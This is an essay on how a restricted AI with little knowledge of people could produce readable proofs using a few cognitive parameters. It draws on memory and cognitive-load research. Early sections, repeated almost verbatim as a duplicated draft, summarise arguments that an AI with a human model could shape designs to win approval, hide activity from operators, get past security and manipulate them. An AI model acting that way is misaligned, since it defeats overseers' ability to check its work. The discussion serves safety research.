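# Specifying readable AI output with a few numbers about human cognitive limits

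## Why an AI with little knowledge of people needs a standard of readability

A restricted AI is an AI system that its designers confine to a technical domain, such as theorem proving, and build to have little or no knowledge of people. The idea comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping very capable systems from doing harm. Designers restrict the system in this way because one without knowledge of how people think will have a hard time deceiving them. But its proofs and engineering designs are of little use to people who cannot follow them, and whether people can follow them depends on facts such as how much they can keep in mind and what they already know. Designers therefore need to give the system some facts about people, but as few as possible. One candidate is a short list of fixed parameters that describe the limits of human cognition and leave out human wishes, beliefs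 and emotions.

The designers are limiting the AI's human model, meaning any representation inside an AI system that predicts how people think, judge or behave. A large language model acquires an enormous one, because it learns from human writing and usually also from people's ratings of its answers. A style checker that flags every sentence of more than forty words has a tiny one.

### Why leave people out

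The argument for doing without human models comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. They observed that most practical safety research instead had systems learn what people want from what people say, do and approve of.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a very capable AI that engineers want to use to design a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first try it on made-up city data, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether to go ahead with the real city depends a good deal on whether the AI has a model of human judgement. If it has none, the designs' apparent quality is decent evidence that they are good. If it has one, it may have shaped part of what the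 engineers see to win their approval, and to that extent their approval is weaker evidence.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the people checking it". The engineers want to know P(G | L), which equals

P(L | G)P(G) / [P(L | G)P(G) + P(L | not G)P(not G)].

In an invented example, half of a system's designs are good, and good designs pass inspection nine times in ten. If bad designs pass only one time in ten, because the system doesn't know what impresses inspectors, then a design that passes is good with probability 0.45/0.50, or 90%. If the system knows enough about inspectors that its bad designs pass eight times in ten, the probability falls to 0.45/0.85, about 53%, even though the same inspectors work just as hard. As defenders of human models would point out, a system that understands people will also produce more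 good designs, but in this example their share would have to rise from half to nearly nine in ten to bring the probability back to 90%.

If the AI has a model of humans, the engineers lose what the paper calls an independent audit. The paper compares this audit to an exam, which measures how well a student knows the material unless she prepared by studying past papers, in which case it measures how well she can pass tests. By the paper's own account, leaving out the human model does not remove the problem altogether. Engineers who reject every design that looks wrong, and adjust the system until nothing looks wrong, are themselves selecting for designs that fool them. According to the paper, this pressure is probably weaker than the pressure from a system optimising directly against a model of its judges. That seems right, since the engineers test and adjust far less often.

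Their other main argument is that a bug in a system that knows a lot about people could be worse than the same bug in one that does not. A good psychological model helps a system predict what its operators will overlook, which makes it easier to get past security measures, hide activity from the operators and manipulate them outright. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They add, with less emphasis, that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. All of this is argued from first principles, without experiments, and they did not claim that it settles the matter.

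By February 2021, when he discussed the question at length with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Garrabrant thought the strongest reason to avoid modelling people was one the 2019 post had left out, which is that it would make AI systems easier to supervise. Overseers who look inside a system might one day be able to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people. He saw much less hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. A rule against modelling people at all would therefore be easier to check than a rule against modelling them for manipulation.

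### What leaving them out costs

When the post came out, Shah had objected in comments that an AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of candidates. A very useful system needs a great many such bits, and a system that has them understands people very well, whether or not anyone meant to give it a human model. On this view, a ban on human models limits how useful a system can be, and developers would have to accept that limit while rivals ignored it. Shah could see that happening only if the world coordinated strongly or one developer got far ahead of everybody else.

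The 2021 conversation raised a problem for both men's positions. A system that learns only from results, such as whether a program ran or a proof went through, need not learn much about people. If people also judge how it reasons, it will learn about them from their judgements. Shah guessed that this might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he admitted he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system he guessed an increase of about 1%, because that work already involves so much information about people.

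So human oversight teaches a system about people. Designers who give it up for that reason get a system whose reasoning nobody has shaped or corrected, and which may reason in very alien ways. Garrabrant thought the two dangers were too different to rank, and he wanted research on both approaches because he was happy with neither. Shah favored oversight, and thought a plan in which people supervise the training with help from AI was more than a hundred times more likely to work than one that avoids human models. He also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people. A science-only system somewhat beyond human ability might well be safer, but one far beyond it, if it had goals of its own, would have reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

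Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded part of this. They gave theorem proving as an example of a task that hardly involves people, and asked how anyone would get from an excellent theorem prover to a better future. They also noted that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

Shah's objection about usefulness seems to me hard to answer for a system that has to plan a city.

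## Why an AI with little knowledge of people needs a standard of readability

A restricted AI is an AI system that its designers confine to a technical domain, such as theorem proving, and build to hold little or no knowledge of people. The idea comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping very capable systems from doing harm. The motive is that a system that does not know how people think will have a hard time deceiving them. But a proof or an engineering design is of little use to people who cannot follow it, and whether they can follow it depends on facts about them, such as how much they can keep in mind and what they already know. Designers therefore need to give the system some of these facts. One candidate for a minimal set is a short list of fixed parameters that describe the limits of human cognition and leave out human wishes, beliefs and emotions.

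The designers are limiting the AI's human model, meaning any representation inside the system that predicts how people think, judge or behave. A large language model acquires a very large human model because it learns from human writing and usually also from people's ratings of its answers, while a style checker that flags every sentence of more than forty words has a tiny one.

### Why leave people out

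The argument for doing without human models comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. They observed that most practical safety research took the opposite approach and had systems learn what people want from what people say, do and approve of.

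Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a mass transit system. Engineers want a very capable AI to design one for a new city. They first try it on made-up city data, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. For Kumar and Garrabrant, whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends a good deal on whether the AI has a model of human judgement. If it has none, the fact that its designs look good is decent evidence that they are good. If it has one, it may have shaped part of what the engineers see to win their approval, and to that extent their approval is weaker evidence.

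Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the people checking it". The engineers want to know P(G | L), which equals

P(L | G)P(G) / [P(L | G)P(G) + P(L | not G)P(not G)].

Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and good designs pass inspection nine times in ten. If bad designs pass only one time in ten, because the system doesn't know what impresses inspectors, then a design that passes is good with probability 0.45/0.50, or 90%. Now suppose the system knows enough about inspectors that its bad designs pass eight times in ten. The same inspectors work just as hard, but the probability that a passing design is good falls to 0.45/0.85, about 53%. Understanding people might also help the system produce more good designs, but in this example their share would have to rise from a half to nearly nine in ten to bring the probability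 back to 90%.

Kumar and Garrabrant say the engineers lose an independent audit, which they compare to an exam. If a student prepares with past papers instead of studying the material, her result shows how well she can pass tests rather than how well she knows the material. They admit that leaving out the human model does not fully remove the problem, because engineers who reject every design that looks wrong, and tinker with the system until nothing does, are selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than that of a system optimising directly against a model of its judges, which is plausible, since the engineers make far fewer rounds of changes.

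Their other main argument is that a builder's mistake could be worse in a system that knows a lot about people than in one that does not. A good psychological model makes it easier for the system to get past security measures, hide activity from its operators and manipulate them, because the model helps it predict what they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. They add, with less emphasis, that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. They argue all of this from first principles, without experiments, and do not claim that it settles the matter.

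By February 2021, when Garrabrant discussed the case at length with Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, he thought the strongest reason to keep a system from modelling people was one that he and Kumar had left out, which was that it would make the system easier to supervise. Overseers who look inside a system might one day be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. He saw much less hope of telling whether a system models people in order to help them or to manipulate them. Overseers could at least check whether a system followed a rule against modelling people at all.

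### What leaving them out costs

Shah had objected in comments under the original post that a ban on human models would limit how useful an AI system could be. A system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number of candidates. A very useful system needs a great many such bits, and a system that has them understands people very well, whether or not anyone meant to give it a human model. Developers who followed the ban would have to accept the limit while rivals ignored it. Shah could see that happening only if the world coordinated strongly or if one developer got far ahead of everybody else.

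In the 2021 conversation, the two men identified a problem for both positions. A system that learns only from results, such as whether a program ran or a proof went through, need not learn much about people. Once people also judge how it reasons, it will learn about them from their judgements. Shah guessed that this might increase the information a physics system absorbs about people tenfold, though he admitted he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system he guessed an increase of about 1%, because that work already exposes it to a lot of information about people.

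So human oversight teaches a system about people. If designers give up oversight to avoid this, nobody shapes or corrects the system's reasoning, which may be very alien. Garrabrant thought the two dangers were too different in kind to rank, and he wanted research on both approaches because he was happy with neither. Shah favored oversight, and thought a plan in which people supervise training with help from AI was more than a hundred times likelier to work than one that avoids human models. He also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people. In his view, a science-only system somewhat beyond human ability might well be safer, but one far beyond it, if it had goals of its own, would have reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

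Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded part of this. They picked theorem proving as an example of a task that hardly involves people, then asked how anyone would use a superb theorem prover to bring about a better future. They also noted that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

Shah's point about usefulness is hard to answer for a system that has to plan a city, but it weakens as the domain becomes more technical. Shah himself favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Theorem proving is about the easiest case, because a program can check the answer without anyone's approval. But even there, the point about oversight applies again once people want proofs they can read. The obvious way to get them is to have mathematicians rate proofs for clarity and train the system on the ratings. The system would learn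 what mathematicians find clear, but it might also learn which gaps they tend to miss and what tone makes them stop checking, which is the sort of knowledge the designers wanted to keep out.

### Correct proofs that people cannot read

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A proof that passes is correct, provided that the formal statement matches the one people have in mind. But the check doesn't limit the proof's length or require meaningful names or explanations, so a correct proof can still be hard for people to read.

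On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI had begun training that model only on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63%. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, though Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research mathematics.

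Reading went much more slowly than writing. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) relayed that many of the papers run to more than 100 pages. A contributor to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list, tried to read the solution, and concluded that as a journal editor he would have binned it. That is one reader's opinion of one paper, but mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London at the end of October made similar complaints about the AI laboratories' papers in general. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* called the papers "almost impenetrable to human minds".

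The same article gives an example of a certificate that does not match the readable text. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, so the computer had not checked the argument that mathematicians had been trying to follow. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two different proofs.

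An unrestricted AI wrote all these manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes it as an "internal frontier model", and systems of that kind learn from huge amounts of human writing, including mathematical exposition. Evidently, a detailed model of people does not guarantee readable output. The reason is less clear. The model may have been unable to write better papers, or OpenAI may not have pressed for them; the company has since promised better exposition in future releases. A restricted AI would be worse placed, because it would lack even the examples of good exposition that a frontier model has seen. Its designers would have to define "readable", and since that seems to mean readable by people, they seem to need a model of people after all.

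### A thin model of the reader

An AI may need only a thin model of people to write readably. A system learns a rich model from human data, and that model can become as detailed as the data allow. A thin model consists of a few parameters that the designers choose and the system does not revise. A rich model of a mathematician might let a system predict which missing step she will fail to notice, while a thin model could tell it only that she is likely to get lost on a page that requires her to remember nine unfamiliar things at once.

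Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had a similar idea. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than "some whitelisted class of models" allows. ("Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks on request.) Such a system could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and the hope is that this would be enough to achieve some very important things. But the restriction would rule out several obvious ways of making progress on AI safety, and most of the other problems of controlling a powerful system would remain.

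A ban on modeling people would also be hard to enforce. The designers would need a class of models that is clearly harmless, and a reliable way to notice whenever the system starts to model a person or something that people have affected. If human monitors had to approve each new topic, they could not keep up with a system that proposed one every second. A commenter on the entry would be shocked if developers accepted such a loss of ability for safety, and thinks a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has something deeply wrong with it anyway.

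The enforcement problem looks more manageable for a theorem prover, since people affect little in its subject matter. The thin model does go against advice from Kumar and Garrabrant, who held that designers should decide at the outset whether to model people very well or not at all. Someone who proposes a thin model is assuming that the harm Kumar and Garrabrant describe comes from knowing what convinces people and what people overlook, and that a few facts about cognitive capacity add little to it.

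The thin model considered here has four parameters:

- Working-memory span is the number of separate items a person can keep in mind at once while reasoning.
- Chunk capacity is how much material one chunk can contain for a given reader, where a chunk is a group of elements that the reader handles as one item because it is already familiar.
- The concept library is the list of definitions and results that the reader is assumed to know already.
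- Step length is how much reasoning the output may leave unstated between one line and the next.

The concept library is a list that could run to thousands of entries, while each of the others could be a single number. Experiments are needed to find out whether one value of any of them suits real readers.

### Three things a reader may want

Here, output is readable if a specified kind of reader can follow and check it step by step in reasonable time. Readers of mathematics want at least three things that "readable" could mean, and a proof can have one without the others.

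The first n odd numbers add up to n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. In the standard proof, we assume the claim holds for n, add the next odd number, 2n + 1, and get n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A schoolchild can check each step, since one is an addition and the other multiplies out a bracket. To follow the whole proof, a reader also has to see why a true first case, together with a step from each case to the next, proves every case. Even then, she may have no idea what odd numbers have to do with squares.

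A picture gives her the idea. Enlarging an n-by-n square of dots by a row, a column and a corner dot takes 2n + 1 dots, the next odd number. She can then apply the idea to cubes. Wrapping layers of dots around three faces of a cube gives layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, so the running totals must be cubes, and they are 1, 8, 27 and 64.

Much of the dismay about OpenAI's release concerned this last ability. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). He gave this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work. *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, in Tom's Hardware, reported the fear that mathematicians may be unable to build on results when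 they do not know how the machine reached them.

Of the four parameters, step length and the concept library affect checking most directly, because they govern whether the reader can get from one line to the next with what she knows. Working-memory span and chunk capacity matter more for following the whole argument, because she has to remember earlier results until they are needed. None of the four measures whether she could apply the idea to cubes.

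## Working-memory span and chunk capacity

To measure a person's memory span, a psychologist usually reads out a list of unrelated items, about one a second, and asks the person to repeat them in order. The lists get longer until the person starts to make mistakes. By a common convention, the span is the length they repeat correctly half the time, so output that requires readers to hold a full span of items in memory gives them as many as they fail to repeat half the time in the laboratory.

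### From seven items to four

The best-known figure for memory span, about seven items, comes from the Harvard psychologist George Miller. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) considered whether memory is limited to a fixed amount of information, measured in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options, so a binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word picked from a list of 1,000 about 10. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits, so a fixed information limit would allow them only two or three such words. When a psychologist named Hayes ran the test, people repeated about five words and about nine binary digits. From binary digits to words, the information in each item grew tenfold, but the span shrank by less than half.

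Miller concluded that the number of items, which he called chunks, limits memory span almost regardless of what each one contains. He admitted that the term was imprecise. Five short words are also about fifteen speech sounds, and they count as five chunks only because the listener already knows English. He suspected that the recurrence of seven in unrelated experiments was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

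Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, reviewed the evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and estimated a limit of three to five chunks. In his view, Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. People can recall about seven items when they can repeat the list under their breath or group the items, but then researchers can't tell how many chunks they are holding. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that limit rehearsal and grouping by having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud while they take in the list, presenting the list too fast to group, or stopping it without warning. He suggested that only the focus of attention has a limited capacity, while other stores, such as memory for sounds just heard, fade with time. He and Zhijian Chen later taught people pairs of words until each pair was familiar. With silent rehearsal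 blocked, people recalled about three chunks from a list, whether the chunks were single words or pairs.

In *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), Cowan put the average limit for young adults at 3 to 5 meaningful items, with individual scores ranging from about two to about six. A reader also has to remember things while doing something else. In 1980, Meredyth Daneman and Patricia Carpenter had twenty college students read sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. The best managed five sentences and the worst two, and students with higher scores also did better on tests of reading comprehension. Following a proof is more like this task than like repeating digits, which is a further reason to plan for fewer than seven items.

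### Relating variables to one another

A reader can have four statements in mind and still not see how the next line follows from them together. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can handle, rather than by the number of items, as Miller had. "Ann is taller than Bob" relates two things, while the formula for velocity, distance divided by time, relates three.

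In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and three colleagues then looked for the upper limit on the number of variables people can process at once. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, that is a two-way interaction. If that difference between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way, and each further variable adds another level of comparison. People can't work out an interaction one part at a time, because they have to consider all the variables together.

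The thirty participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. They saw a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic and chose the wording that described it correctly. Each variable had two values. The experimenters compared two three-way interactions with one four-way interaction, so that people read about the same number of words and bars in both cases.

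People were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three. With five they did no better than guessing, and Halford's team concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. Confidence fell along with performance, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The university also relayed a warning that workers who face too many variables, for instance under time pressure, may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves some aspects out, and so decide wrongly. Someone checking a proof this way might believe she had checked a step when she had checked an easier one.

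Halford's experiment had thirty participants and one kind of puzzle, and a sentence about a five-way difference of differences is hard to read in itself. Other tasks with four elements cause much less trouble. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (2022), Du and Sun gave 220 college students sets of comparisons such as "B is less than G" and asked them to put the letters in order without making notes. The students averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four, a statistically reliable but tiny drop. The drop was probably so small because a person can order two letters, then fit in the third, then the fourth, whereas Halford's graphs can't be worked through in steps like that. So the limit of four seems to apply to a single indivisible step, and a system that can split a step into smaller ones can often avoid the limit. Learning researchers call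 the number of elements that people must consider together "element interactivity".

Having the material on the page also helps more with one limit than with the other. A reader who forgets a statement can look back at it, though this takes some time. Halford's participants failed even though they were looking at the graph.

### What chess players see

How much fits into one chunk depends on experience, and the classic evidence comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) had a master, a strong amateur (class A in the American ratings) and a beginner look at a board for five seconds and then set up the position from memory. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. In others, the experimenters placed the pieces at random.

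| Player | Pieces correct, real middle game | Pieces correct, random position |
|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | 2.0 |
| Class A player | about 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | about 4 | 3.0 |

The master remembered pieces placed at random no better than the beginner did, so his advantage on real positions had to come from what he knew. Chase and Simon timed the pauses between pieces as players rebuilt a position, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other often defended one another, stood side by side or were of the same kind. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one little more often than chance would predict. By this measure, the master's first chunk from a real middle game averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Most of the master's chunks were standard formations, such as pawn chains or a castled king with its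 defenders. Chase and Simon thought it most likely that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the contents from long-term memory.

Chase and Simon had expected all three chess players to recall the same number of chunks, but the master averaged 7.7 per position, the class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. They could not tell why, but the master may have filled in part of the board from his knowledge of where pieces usually stand, or he may have combined his chunks into larger units.

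Chase and Simon tested only one player at each level, so their result for random boards also needed checking. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), the source of the table's figures for random positions, collected thirteen experiments with such positions. The strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. The advantage is small, about one piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale that ranks chess players, compared with about five pieces for positions from real games. Gobet and Simon explain it by the vast number of patterns that strong players know, usually estimated at around 50,000 for a master, some of which will sometimes appear on a random board by accident.

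### Chunks as compressed data

Miller had already described chunking as a change of code. Hardly anyone can repeat the eighteen binary digits 101000100111001110. A person who has learned to read each group of three as one digit between 0 and 7 can turn them into 504716, which most people can repeat. Miller reported that Sidney Smith, a psychologist who drilled himself in such codes, could repeat about 40 binary digits.

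In 2012 Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman defined a chunk precisely, as a unit in the shortest possible code for the material. They tested people on lists of digits that contained regular runs, such as 2 3 4 5 or 8 6 4, and found that recall depended more on the number of runs than on the number of digits. People could recall three or four runs, which Mathy and Feldman calculated to be equivalent to about seven digits in a list of ordinary regularity. Cowan's number may therefore describe the same limit as Miller's, measured after compression instead of before.

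How far a reader can compress a text depends on what they already know, so nobody can determine the load on a reader from the text alone. A group theorist takes in "H is a normal subgroup of G" as one fact. A student who met the definition this morning has to think of a group G, a subgroup H, any element g of G, any element h of H, and the requirement that ghg⁻¹ lies in H. A program that counts symbols, or even statements, gives the same total for both readers, so a restricted AI can't apply a limit of four chunks without a list of what the reader already handles as a unit.

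Even with such a list, the load depends on what the step does with the concept. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates this with velocity. Someone who reads her speed from a dial is dealing with one variable, but to work out what would happen to it if the journey took twice as long, she has to go back to distance and time. Similarly, a group theorist has one item to hold in mind when a proof only mentions a normal subgroup, but she has to unpack the definition when the proof uses it.

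Smith's work with codes also bears on definitions that a text introduces. Before he drilled himself, he taught his codes to twenty people, who studied them for five or ten minutes, until they said they understood. All their spans for binary digits grew, but by less than the codes should have allowed. Miller's explanation was that they lost part of the next group while they were still translating the last one. A reader who understands a new definition on page two is in much the same position on page three, so a system that immediately counts the new term as a single item will underestimate the reader's load.

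### Readers who exceed the usual span

In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student, S.F., who raised his digit span from 7 to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six.

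In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch used such cases to build a general account called long-term working memory. In their account, a skilled person stores material in long-term memory as she goes and keeps in mind only the cues for retrieving it. They thought practised readers of ordinary prose do this too, because readers interrupted by an unrelated task between sentences lose a little time but hardly any comprehension. Gobet and Simon found similar evidence in chess. In *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), they showed strong players up to five boards in a row, for five seconds each. Recall got worse with each additional board, but the experts still placed more pieces than a theory of about seven plain chunks could explain.

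A mathematician reading a proof in her own field may be able to recall many more than four earlier results, because she can attach them to an outline she knows well. S.F.'s results with letters suggest that she would lose most of this advantage in someone else's field. The skill may also do little to help her relate variables to one another, since Halford's participants had practice with graphs like the ones they failed on.

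### Slots or a divisible resource

Psychologists also disagree about what a capacity of four consists of. On one view, working memory has a few slots, each holding one item. In 1997 Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people coloured squares and, after a short gap, asked whether any had changed. People were almost perfect with up to three squares and got steadily worse from four onwards. In 2008 Weiwei Zhang and Luck asked people to pick the remembered colour from a colour wheel, which shows how far off each answer is. With more than about three squares, people guessed more often, but the colours they remembered were no less precise, as one would expect if the extra squares had no slot.

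On the other view, memory divides a single resource among everything a person tries to remember. Also in 2008, Paul Bays and Masud Husain found that people remembered the position and angle of objects less precisely when they had two to remember than when they had one. Precision kept falling smoothly as the number of objects grew, with no sudden change at four. Objects that a person was about to look at got a larger share of the resource, which left less for the others.

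If the slot view is right, a single number expresses the limit well, and a rule that allows four items makes sense because a fifth would push another out. Under the resource view, there is no fixed cutoff. Each added statement blurs all the others a little, so a designer who sets the limit at four is choosing how much blurring to accept. She would also have reason to weight items by complexity, because one long condition with three exceptions could use more of the resource than several short ones.

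The debate is unresolved, and most of the experiments test memory for colours and angles, which people can remember with varying precision. A condition such as "n is odd" leaves little room for such variation. But a reader might well remember that an earlier line put an upper bound on n, forget whether n can equal the bound, and could then accept a false step. A designer who is unsure which view is right loses little by choosing a lower number, since fewer items help under both.

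### A thin model that designers have used

In their 1983 book *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell described the Model Human Processor, which represents a computer user as a few memories and three processors, one each for perceiving, thinking and moving. They took its parameters from published experiments and gave each a typical value and a range.

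| Parameter | Typical value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle of the perceptual processor | 100 ms | 50–200 ms |
| One cycle of the cognitive processor | 70 ms | 25–170 ms |
| One cycle of the motor processor | 70 ms | 30–100 ms |
| One eye movement | 230 ms | 70–700 ms |
| Working memory on its own | 3 chunks | 2.5–4.1 chunks |
| Working memory with help from long-term memory | 7 chunks | 5–9 chunks |
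| Time for a memory of one chunk to half fade | 73 s | 73–226 s |
| Time for a memory of three chunks to half fade | 7 s | 5–34 s |

A designer can predict how long a user takes to press a key when a symbol appears by adding one cycle of each processor, which gives 100 + 70 + 70 = 240 milliseconds. The fastest values give 105 milliseconds and the slowest 470. Long before Cowan's review, Card, Moran and Newell also included two working-memory capacities in the model, a smaller one and a larger one that includes what long-term memory contributes.

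The same three researchers had also devised a simpler method, the Keystroke-Level Model, in which a designer lists the keystrokes, pointing movements and pauses for thought in a task and adds up a standard time for each. They tested it on ten computer systems, and its predictions for individual tasks were off by 21%, which is accurate enough to choose between two designs. When the telephone company NYNEX was considering new workstations for its operators, Wayne Gray, Bonnie John and Michael Atwood used a later descendant of the method to predict that the new machines would be slower than the old ones, contrary to what people expected. A field trial confirmed this, and they estimated that the slower machines would cost almost $2 million a year.

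These predictions concern skilled people who carry out a familiar routine without mistakes. The models predict little about beginners, errors, or how a user works out what to do when she does not know, and reading a new proof mostly requires working things out. The models' successes also came mostly from their time parameters. The Keystroke-Level Model has no memory capacity, only a fixed allowance of 1.35 seconds for each act of mental preparation. Card, Moran and Newell showed that a designer can make useful predictions about people from a dozen numbers that include nothing about what anybody wants or believes. It takes separate evidence to show that a memory limit predicts whether people will understand a text.

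### A number a designer could defend

For an educated adult reading outside her specialty, the safest limit seems to be three unfamiliar items to consider together in one step. Cowan's average of four would be too much for many readers, since some people manage only two or three. Halford's participants made more mistakes at four even though they were trained for their task. Small failures also add up over a long proof. A reader who loses track at one in twenty demanding steps has only about a one in eight chance of following forty such steps without a slip. She can recover by rereading, but that takes up the time the limit was meant to save.

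A limit of four items is defensible for readers trained in the subject, provided that the system counts a concept as one item only if they have used it often, and not if they met it a page ago. Raising the limit to seven for specialists would be a mistake. Specialists differ from other readers mostly in having bigger chunks, so the system can credit them with a longer list of known concepts and keep the limit at four. A limit of seven fits material that a person can repeat to herself, such as a telephone number.

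It is harder to set a number for chunk capacity. The chess master's largest chunks averaged about four pieces, and Smith gained almost nothing once he packed more than four binary digits into a chunk. These results give some support to a rule that a new definition may combine at most three or four familiar parts. But each part can itself be a chunk that took years to build, so limiting the number of parts doesn't limit how much the definition contains. How much a reader already handles as one part depends on her history, which the designer can't control. Nearly all the figures for span come from students and university staff, so a designer would have to measure span for other readers.

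## Cognitive load research: difficulty depends on what the reader knows

John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why people learn more from some materials than from others with the same content. In this theory, the limit on working memory applies only to new information, because learners handle familiar material in large chunks.

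The theory divides the load into two parts. Intrinsic load comes from the material. *Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) contrasts learning foreign flags with learning how the lymphatic system works. A student can learn the flag of Chad without thinking about any other flag, but to understand the lymphatic system she has to relate the thymus, spleen, bone marrow and lymph nodes to one another. Extraneous load comes from the way a teacher or writer presents the material. If a diagram of the lymphatic system labels the parts with numbers and the names are in a key on the other side of the page, the student has to remember each number while she turns the page, which doesn't help her understand the system.

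The two loads add up, and learning suffers when the sum exceeds the capacity of working memory. If a student can handle four items at once, material that takes up two leaves her room to hunt for labels, but material that takes up all four does not. Poor presentation should therefore do the most harm when the material is complex. In 1994 Sweller and Paul Chandler tested this by teaching people to use computer programs. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) reports that the layout of the instructions made a large difference when learners had to relate many things at once, and none when they could learn things one at a time.

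Paul Ginns found a similar pattern in 2006, when he pooled experiments on placing related information together. The benefit was 0.78 standard deviations with complex material and 0.28 with simple material. Researchers in this field usually report results as the gap between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations and written d or g. A gap of 0.5 puts the average member of the better group ahead of about 69% of the other group.

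### Counting the elements in one equation

Sweller and his colleagues estimate both kinds of load by counting interacting elements. An element, like a chunk, is whatever a given learner handles as one item. Elements that can be learned separately do not add to each other's load. The periodic table is hard to memorise because it is long, but the load at any moment stays low, since a learner can remember that Na stands for sodium without thinking of chlorine.

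Chen and colleagues count 28 elements for a novice who is learning to solve a/b = c for a:

| What the novice has to take in | Running count |
|---|---|
| The five symbols of a/b = c | 5 |
| The aim, which is to find a | 6 |
| The b underneath, the fact that she can remove it, the multiplication by b that does so, and the result, ab/b | 10 |
| The need to keep the two sides equal, the right-hand side, and its multiplication by b | 13 |
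| The seven symbols of ab/b = cb | 20 |
| On the left, the b on top cancels the b underneath and leaves a by itself | 27 |
| a = cb is the solution | 28 |

Someone who knows algebra remembers the whole solution as one element, so her count is 1. Chen and colleagues give only these two extremes. By the same procedure, a student who is used to multiplying both sides of an equation but has never seen this one would have to deal with about three elements when reading the same line: b divides a, multiplying by b undoes that, and the answer is cb.

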